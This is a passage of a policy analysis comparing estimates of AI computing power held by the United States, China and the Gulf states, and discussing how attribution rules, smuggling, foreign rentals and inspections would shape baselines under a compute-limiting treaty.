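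People who quote the figure often drop the date or change its meaning. A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins et al. keeps both, putting almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on American soil as of May 2025. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, says the United States "controls" about 75 per cent and dates the data 2025–26. But Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it.

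### What the other estimates count

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, credits American cloud providers with about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80 per cent. According to *Data Center Deluge* (2026), a weekly market note from the fund manager Payden & Rygel, 93 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

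*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted chips without weighting them by performance. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The market research firm ABI Research measures electric power instead. The regional figures in its *Where Is AI Data Center Demand Growth Being Driven?* (2026) add up to 20.1 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity, of which 8.2 gigawatts, or 41 per cent, is American.

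| Estimate | Date | Unit | Attribution rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues: US 75%, China 15% | March 2025 | 16-bit operations per second | Location | 10–20% of world capacity |
| King: US 80% | End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Owner's headquarters, roughly | Nearly all chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |
| Payden & Rygel: US 93% | July 2026 | "AI compute capacity", undefined | Location | Not stated |
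| CSIS: US 14.3 million, China 4.6 million | End of 2025, projected | Chips, unweighted | Nationality of the companies with access | Two countries, without smuggled chips or Chinese use of foreign clouds |
| ABI Research: US 41% | 2026 | Gigawatts | Location | All regions |

### Counting by the owner's headquarters

King's 80 per cent is only an approximate count of American-owned chips. She started with the 20 million and subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not sell cloud services. This excludes Meta and xAI, which are American, but includes Epoch AI's category of other buyers, some of which are not American.

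The seven American companies in the previous section's ownership table hold about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or 79 per cent of the world total, and Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent belongs to smaller owners of various nationalities. American-headquartered owners therefore hold between 79 per cent of the total, if none of the smaller owners is American, and about 94 per cent, if all of them are. King's figure is near the bottom of this range because she leaves out 2.9 million units at Meta and xAI but includes a little over 3 million that belong to the smaller owners, and these two departures from a headquarters count almost cancel out.

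American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. This count also goes by the operator's nationality, but it would be of little use to negotiators because it combines the two main rivals and counts a small data centre the same as a huge one.

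### Where the 93 per cent comes from

Payden & Rygel do not name a source for the 93 per cent figure in the text of their note. The Australian firm GSFM reposted the note under the title of its chart, *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*. That title suggests the figure comes from Epoch AI's data-centre database, the successor to the retired dataset, but neither firm confirms this.

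If that is the source, the figure describes a sample of data centres that Epoch AI found through news, permits and satellite images, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 78 per cent.

The size of the resulting error depends on how much more completely the database covers American sites than foreign ones. Let r be that ratio. If the database shows an American share of 93 per cent, then:

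true American share = 93 / (93 + 7r)

If the database covers American and foreign sites equally well, the American share is 93 per cent. If it is twice as complete for American sites, the share is 87 per cent. The share falls to 75 per cent if the database is 4.4 times as complete for American sites, which would happen if Epoch AI had found about 56 per cent of American capacity and 13 per cent of foreign capacity. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which should reduce the difference in coverage, but it does not publish separate coverage rates.

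Payden & Rygel's earlier note, *Share of global AI compute by country* (2025), gives another reason to doubt the 93 per cent figure. It put the American share at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at 16, close to the figures from Pilz and colleagues. According to the July 2026 note, American capacity more than tripled in twelve months. If it grew from 72 units to 216 and then made up 93 per cent of the total, capacity in the rest of the world must have shrunk from 28 units to 16. For the American share to reach 93 per cent without capacity falling elsewhere, American capacity would have had to grow more than fivefold. The rise from 72 to 93 per cent most likely reflects a switch to a different dataset between the two notes rather than a trend.

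A 93 per cent American share would also leave only 1.4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 for all other countries. Chinese companies own just over 1 million, most of which are presumably in China. That would leave fewer than 400,000 for Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and South-East Asia combined.

### Counting chips or power instead of computing power

The CSIS numbers imply a three-to-one American lead, much narrower than in Epoch AI's ownership data. CSIS counts every accelerator equally. Its Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips, weakened models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Barath Harithas, who wrote the paper, notes that the real gap is wider because American companies have better chips.

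Both counts of China's chips could be roughly right. The 4.6 million accelerators would amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents if the average chip had a little over a fifth of an H100's computing power. But the CSIS total is a projection that assumes Nvidia would make its planned deliveries to China despite changing export controls, so some of those chips may never have arrived. The paper also gives the Chinese total as 4.6 million in the text and 4.8 million in a heading, while the listed components add up to 4.59 million.

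An unweighted count would be the most attractive basis for a quota for China. China would have about 24 per cent of the two countries' combined chips, compared with about 6 per cent of their combined H100-equivalents if only the seven American companies are counted on the US side. The benefit would last only if China could replace its weak chips with strong ones under the same ceiling, and export controls now limit that.

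ABI Research's figures need more caution because the same web page gives two world totals for 2026, 20.1 gigawatts in a regional table and 11.5 in the answer to a reader's question. The American 8.2 gigawatts is 71 per cent of the smaller total. That total is too low for the end of the year, since the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment by late 2026. The American figure may also be too low, because Epoch AI's five largest sites, all in the United States, total 4.4 gigawatts, more than half of what ABI Research assigns to the whole country.

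ABI Research also defines AI capacity more broadly. It covers more than 2,500 live data centres in the United States and almost 1,900 in Europe, and classes 40 per cent of capacity in the United States, 37 per cent in Europe and 44 per cent in China as dedicated to AI. Because these shares are so similar, its method spreads AI capacity across the world much as ordinary data centres are spread, whereas estimates from chip sales concentrate it among a few American buyers.

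Power is a loose measure of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, and about 1,240 at Stargate Abilene. Under a ceiling in megawatts, Amazon could replace the older hardware at New Carlisle and increase the site's computing capacity by more than half without exceeding its limit. However, an inspector could check compliance with a power limit by reading a meter, without entering the building.

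### An American data centre in Indonesia

A site on the Indonesian island of Batam shows how the same chips can count toward different baselines. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates that Oracle runs chips equivalent to 84,000 H100s there, in three buildings with 72 megawatts of power for computing. The Edge Singapore reports that Oracle leases the buildings from DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre operator that is the international arm of the Chinese company GDS.

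The users of the Batam chips are not public. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that ByteDance rents all of them.

| Attribution rule | State whose baseline gains 84,000 units |
|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Indonesia |
| Headquarters of the chips' owner, Oracle | United States |
| Headquarters of the building's operator, DayOne | Singapore |
| Headquarters of the user, assumed to be ByteDance | China |

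If the third rule looked through DayOne to its parent company, the chips might count as Chinese there too.

The 84,000 units matter little to the United States, since they are about half of one per cent of what the seven large American owners hold. They would add about 8 per cent to the holdings of Chinese companies and could well be most of Indonesia's national baseline. If the treaty let each party choose its own rule, Indonesia could declare the chips by location, the United States by ownership and China by use. The same 84,000 units would then be counted three times, creating 252,000 units of entitlement.

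Malaysia has a much larger site, but it is unclear which country its chips would count toward under an ownership rule. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the site at 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI could not identify who owns the chips. A location rule would assign them to Malaysia immediately. Under an ownership rule, Malaysia would first have to make DayOne or its customers disclose who paid for the hardware.

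The US government has tried a mixture of the two rules. Its January 2025 export rule capped the chips that most countries could import, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains. Each country in the middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could buy computing power equal to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as much if it aligned its controls with those of the US. These countries could get around the cap by working with cloud companies vetted by the US government. An Indonesian company's chips would have counted toward Indonesia's cap, but a vetted American company's chips in Indonesia would not. The US withdrew the rule in May 2025, but American negotiators could revive the idea in a treaty, and host countries would have good reason to resist it.

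### How much American capacity stands abroad

The difference between an ownership rule and a location rule depends on how many American-owned chips are outside the United States. The hyperscalers do not publish how many of their AI chips are at home and how many are abroad. Of the 21 large cloud and internet companies in TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the broadest data-centre footprints, with sites in many countries. However, a count of data centres does not show how many hold AI chips.

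Subtracting the share of the world's AI computing power located in the United States from the share American companies own doesn't reliably show how much they hold abroad either. American companies own at least 79 per cent and, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues, 75 per cent is in the United States. The four-point difference would suggest at least 800,000 H100-equivalents abroad. But the two shares come from different dates, units and samples, and the location share could easily be off by more than four points.

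American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI puts the cost of the Batam site at $2.7 billion. As a rough estimate, $21 billion would pay for about eight sites at that price, or some 650,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, and much of that capacity is still to come.

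The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new South-East Asian capacity under five-to-seven-year contracts. These contracts are legal under current American law. A rule based on use would assign the chips to China, so each of the three main attribution rules would assign a large part of the region's capacity to a different set of states.

If the treaty counted chips by location instead of ownership, the American baseline would fall by about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth, for every 10 per cent of the seven American companies' chips that are abroad. Chinese companies own fewer than 1.6 million in total. The same chips could give a host country such as Malaysia a substantial quota where it would otherwise have almost none.

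### Which results survive a change of rule

The United States comes first in every estimate by location or ownership. Even in ABI Research's table, where its share is smallest, it has more than twice the capacity of Europe, the next largest region. It would almost certainly come first by use as well. King estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through the cloud, and she considers the lower figure much more likely. At the higher figure they might rival American users, but they would have to rent all the capacity that she thinks is commercially available anywhere.

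An American majority is nearly as secure. Only the sum of ABI Research's regional figures contradicts it, and that sum does not match the firm's own world total. Negotiators could therefore take it as settled that a freeze would leave the United States with more than half of the world's AI computing power, whether counted by location or by ownership.

Ownership data put the American share between 79 and 94 per cent. Location data put it at 75 or 93 per cent, but both figures come from partial samples, and the second is probably too high. China's position is even less certain. Pilz and colleagues find twice as much computing power in China as in the European Union, but ABI Research gives Europe slightly more AI power capacity than China, 3.5 gigawatts against 3.1. A treaty that counted megawatts could therefore leave China third. Counting unweighted chips would give China a share several times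 larger than counting H100-equivalents would.

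## What China holds and what it would declare

China's stock is harder to count than America's because Chinese companies buy some chips legally from Nvidia and AMD, buy others from Chinese makers, obtain smuggled ones, and rent more in foreign data centres. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips gave China about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Including smuggled and rented chips would more than double that share, but a treaty might not count either as China's.

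### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI puts China's holdings at just over 5 per cent of the world total, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland companies bought legally. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

Aqib Zakaria gives more detail in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

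| Source of chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800, before the October 2023 controls | 435,000 | 217,000 |
| Nvidia H20, until April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | 701,000 |
| Nine smaller Chinese makers | 1.2 million | 204,000 |

Epoch AI's total leaves out the smaller makers, which include the chip divisions of Alibaba and Baidu. Without them, Zakaria's figures come to 1.16 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The match is weak confirmation because he took many of his inputs from Epoch AI.

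Each weakened H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving finished models. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s, but are therefore more useful than that many H100s to a company with many users.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure draws on two estimates of this total, one based on the chips that disappeared outside China and the other on the black market inside it.

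For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the shipments alleged in indictments and news investigations. They total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for 252,000 of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

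Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known smuggling cases reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies a true total of 600,000. A rate of 10 per cent implies 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 per cent implies under 190,000. Epoch AI considers every rate from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, which is the main reason its range is so wide. Its central value of 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

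The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025. It puts each dealer's annual sales at about 200 to 12,000 chips and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

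The median estimate is 530,000 from the case list and 700,000 from the dealer count. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the cases. Averaging narrows the range, so the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000). The combined range is probably too narrow, because the two methods share some cases, and the Supermicro servers may well be among those that reporters saw on sale in China.

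Other researchers reached similar numbers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, building on their work, estimated 378,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, compared with Epoch AI's 466,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with ChinaTalk at 452,000 and Epoch AI at 660,000, because Epoch AI thinks more of the 2025 chips were from Blackwell, a newer and faster Nvidia generation.

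Later evidence points to large volumes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The American government has since confirmed that it is criminally investigating Megaspeed. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the company reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, compared with the $4.6 billion figure Epoch AI had in April.

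### Chips rented in foreign data centres

Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies could use 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He added up known clusters, mostly in South-East Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The four major American cloud providers would not tell him what share of their chips serves Chinese customers.

The rented stock kept growing in 2026. ChinaTalk reports that sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, and that their tenants are probably Chinese. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, most likely ByteDance.

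In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in April, although the number of rented chips had not fallen. It now puts that number at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate. Most of the change must therefore come from assumptions in the new model about chips inside China. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

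The American government has begun to restrict these rentals. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could be a generous exception for a company like ByteDance. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor to Northern Virginia until Washington extends the rule to American data centres.

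If a treaty counted chips by user, Washington could use these licences to shrink China's baseline before the cut-off date, though it couldn't use them to remove chips already in China from the count.

### ChinaTalk's two totals

Zakaria's layers add up to 2.84 million H100-equivalents: 0.46 million legal imports, 0.45 million smuggled chips, 0.90 million Chinese-made chips and 1.03 million rented ones. His 90 per cent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. He rounds the total to 2.8 million, but his colleague Nick Corvino quotes it as about 2.7 million.

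Corvino approached the question from the demand side in a ChinaTalk article published a day later. He estimated how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need, without first seeing Zakaria's result, and also arrived at 2.8 million. His calculation has four steps:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
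- Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so these services need 237,000 / 0.55 = 431,000.
- Training needs a further 128,000, which brings the installed minimum to about 558,000.
- Only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the total is 558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The result depends heavily on the last percentage. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

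The last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between requests or training runs. Corvino's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year equals 34,000 chips working around the clock, which brings the number busy at an average moment to about 271,000. If those are 20 per cent of the stock, the total is 271,000 / 0.20 = 1.36 million, less than half his figure. The close match between the two articles is therefore poor evidence that 2.8 million is right.

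### China's share, layer by layer

The world total of 20 million H100-equivalents already includes smuggled and rented chips, because Nvidia's sales include them. Counting them as China's lowers another owner's count by the same amount. Only chips from the smaller Chinese makers add to the total, raising it to 20.2 million. The table uses Epoch AI's medians for legal imports, Huawei and smuggling, and Zakaria's for the rest.

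| Layer added | H100-equivalents | China's running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 0.2 million | 1.3 million | 6.4% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.96 million | 9.7% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.99 million | 14.8% |

The share before rentals would be 7.9 per cent with Epoch AI's low smuggling estimate and 14.4 per cent with its high one. The last row is close to the 15 per cent that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, but this is a coincidence, because they counted machines located in China.

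Some chips may still appear twice in the table. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs never left Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them there, they belong in the last row and not among the smuggled chips.

A newer estimate from customs records supports the third row. Epoch AI calculates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, is in China and 72 per cent is in the United States. This estimate covers more of 2026 than the third row does, so the two are not strictly comparable.

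### New supply in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The licensing rule that followed in January capped sales to China at half of what American customers buy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that companies had applied by May 2026 to export 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports. The government approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

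None of them had reached their buyers by May, and in July an American official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. Beijing held up the imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

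*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 2026, then stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason. The H100s in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases were priced at $25,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

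Huawei is now China's largest source of new computing power. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is likely to ship.

Huawei's main obstacle is that Chinese factories make too little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei therefore designed half of its 2026 chips, the 950PR model, to use a slower, more plentiful kind. About 510,000 of its other 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

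Early in the year, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 60 per cent of it in legally imported H200s and 25 per cent in Huawei chips. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, like the similar B200, that means the equivalent of 480,000 H100s from H200s and 200,000 from Huawei. By November, the mainland had apparently received only a small part of the H200s, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei was more than four times his. His H200 forecast would still be roughly right if Beijing released the chips held in Hong Kong.

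The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumes in a scenario that 276,000 chips will be smuggled in 2026, or 4 per cent of planned American production, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

### What China would gain by declaring or hiding chips

Legal imports and Chinese-made chips would count toward China's baseline under any of the three attribution rules. Chips rented abroad would count toward it only if the treaty counted chips by user. Otherwise Oracle, DayOne's customers or the host governments would declare them. If the treaty counted chips by location and treated Hong Kong as part of China, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase a Chinese baseline of 1.3 million by almost half.

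Smuggled chips would raise the baseline only if China admitted to having them. Under a lasting quota with a right to replace old chips, declaring 660,000 of them would increase China's entitlement by half, from 1.3 million to 1.96 million. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so their owners would have little to fear at home. Their foreign suppliers would have more to fear, because MIRI's draft treaty calls for serial numbers where available, and American investigators could use them to trace each chip to its first buyer.

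Beijing would therefore probably ask for an amnesty. Washington could reply that it will not reward smuggling with a permanent quota. Even if the two governments agreed, they would have to prevent the same chips from being declared twice. Megaspeed could declare 136,000 GPUs from its invoices while Chinese companies declared the 50,000 of them that had gone missing.

If the treaty exempted existing chips only until they wore out, China would gain nothing lasting by declaring smuggled ones and might prefer to keep them secret. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 660,000 H100-equivalents working together could perform 10^24 operations in under half an hour. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, but a tenth of them in one place could do the same in less than five hours.

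A quota would also tempt China to overstate its holdings, especially of Huawei chips, because no foreign seller has records of them. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If all were 910Cs, the two estimates would differ by about 460,000 H100-equivalents. China could also declare dead chips, which MIRI's draft would count as working.

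China could gain from Huawei's chips without any false declaration, because the baseline would credit them at rated speed. Epoch AI thinks they deliver a smaller share of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's chips do, mainly because Huawei's software is less mature. If they do three-quarters as much work per rated unit as Nvidia's, China's 701,000 units of Ascends would do the work of about 526,000. The other 175,000 would be spare entitlement that China could later fill with better chips, if it could buy them.

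### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could compare the serial numbers on Nvidia chips with the company's sales records. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's inventory showed that tens of thousands of GPUs were missing but not where they had gone. Customs records alone might show much less. The American non-profit C4ADS searched trade data for 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through third countries, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware). The alleged Supermicro shipments were worth almost 200 times as much.

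Inspectors would need factory records for Huawei chips. They could use purchases of high-bandwidth memory to set an upper limit on the number of 910Cs and 950DTs, but not 950PRs, which don't use that memory.

Satellite images can reveal large sites but not which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. It combines images of the site and its cooling equipment with company disclosures and assumes that the chips are Ascends. Assuming the same computing power per megawatt as at Stargate Abilene would instead give about 210,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to go inside to confirm which chips are there.

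### Moolenaar's ten-to-one rule

American politicians already discuss a fixed ratio between American and Chinese stocks of AI chips, but as a rule for exports. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, first proposed a limit on quality. In July 2025 he asked the government to limit exports to chips only slightly better than those China could make itself, according to *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* in Tom's Hardware. By December he was arguing that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip, according to *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* in The Straits Times.

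His later proposal would allow exports only while the total computing power of American AI data centres is at least ten times China's. If the ratio fell below ten to one, sales would stop until it recovered. American intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio once a year.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, put the current lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and would aim for 8 or 9 to 1. They support a ratio in principle but object to estimating it yearly, because intelligence agencies are not set up for commercial research and one wrong estimate would let through or block a whole year of orders for chips that last several years.

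The rule's outcome would depend on which Chinese chips the agencies counted. The seven large American owners hold 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the table shows that total divided by different estimates of China's stock.

| What counts as Chinese | China's stock | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and all Chinese-made chips | 1.3 million | 12.1 to 1 |
| The same plus smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.59 million | 9.9 to 1 |
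| The same plus smuggled chips, median | 1.96 million | 8.0 to 1 |
| The same plus smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.9 million | 5.4 to 1 |

If China had no smuggled chips, Nvidia could sell it another 270,000 H100-equivalents before the American lead fell to 10 to 1. Under the median smuggling estimate, Nvidia could sell none, because the lead is already below 10 to 1. Counting smaller American owners would raise that lead to at most 9.3 to 1.

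Moolenaar's rule would restrict American sales, but it would not limit American holdings or Chinese production. A treaty that fixed the ratio at ten to one would also limit Chinese production, so it would need Beijing's consent.

None of these American analyses quotes a Chinese official or scholar on a treaty that would lock in the present gap. Chinese officials have commented on export controls. After the November 2026 rule, the Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. The ministry was objecting to American trade restrictions, and Beijing might take a different view of a limit that bound both countries.

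Beijing's handling of the H200s is a better clue to its priorities. It kept hundreds of thousands of them waiting in Hong Kong to protect the market for Chinese chips. If it had expected a treaty to set quotas from existing holdings, it would have had reason to bring in every chip it could before they were counted.

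## What the Gulf states hold and what they have only announced

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 gigawatts of AI data centres. In early 2026 the whole Middle East probably had about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The two states would get very little from a treaty baseline that counted only existing chips, but they would be large holders if it also counted their plans.

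### The chips that are running

No Gulf government publishes a count of its AI chips, so an estimate has to start from electric power. ABI Research puts the Middle East's active AI capacity at 223 megawatts in 2026. The number of chips a megawatt can run depends on how new they are. Assuming 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a little more than at Amazon's New Carlisle site:

223 MW × 864 H100-equivalents per MW = about 193,000

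193,000 ÷ 20 million in the world = about 1 per cent

At Stargate Abilene's higher density the answer would be 277,000, or 1.4 per cent.

The larger uncertainty is how much of the region's capacity serves AI. ABI Research's estimate of 223 megawatts is 24 per cent of the region's installed capacity, so the total is about 930 megawatts. That total is believable, because *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites a trade association that counted about 1 gigawatt in the Gulf at the end of 2024, including sites under construction. But most of that capacity served ordinary cloud computing, and if the true AI share were 12 per cent, the 223-megawatt estimate would halve.

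The estimate could also be too high if the 223 megawatts include cooling. Gulf data centres draw about 1.8 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment, according to Alexander, so only 124 megawatts would be left for computing, enough for 107,000 H100-equivalents. Half-empty halls or older chips would lower the figure further. ABI Research published its numbers in February 2026, just before the war with Iran, so they don't account for the Iranian strikes that damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March. It is unclear whether those data centres held AI chips.

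According to the trade association, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia each had about 40 per cent of Gulf capacity. If AI chips are distributed the same way, each country has roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity use offers a partial check on the Emirati stock. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Emirati data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 342 megawatts. If AI accounted for 24 per cent of that, it used 82 megawatts. That is enough for 71,000 H100-equivalents if none of the power went to cooling, and 39,000 if cooling took its usual share. The Emirati stock was therefore probably well below 100,000.

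### Stargate UAE and Microsoft's Emirati chips

The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The presidents of both countries attended the campus's unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

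The partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this stage as almost finished and quotes a state AI company executive as saying that work never stopped during the war. But at the end of October, The National reported that the project's progress was still unclear. The rating agency S&P expects the full gigawatt to take about three years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026).

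The first 200 megawatts would hold 173,000 H100-equivalents at 864 per megawatt, more than twice the estimate for all the AI chips in the Emirates today. The number could be nearer 250,000, because the site will presumably get new chips like Abilene's.

The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are only planned. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that six people told Reuters the government was revising the plan because of the war. The National describes a network of smaller sites with underground halls, air defences and duplicate power supplies. Each site would need its own grid connection, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

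Even without the war, the full campus would need a quarter as much electricity as the Emirates now consume. A solar plant with batteries, due in 2027, and a new gas plant should together supply 2 gigawatts. Building costs are rising too. In Semafor's *UAE AI development faces bottlenecks, executives say*, the co-founder of a storage supplier to G42 estimates that large data-centre projects cost at least twice as much as they did five months earlier.

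Microsoft has disclosed more about its Emirati chips than most owners have. In November 2025 it wrote that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so together these amount to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of Microsoft's total chip holdings. Microsoft and G42 also plan to add 200 megawatts through Khazna, the company that runs most Emirati data centres. ABI Research expected the first part before the end of 2026.

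### What Humain has built

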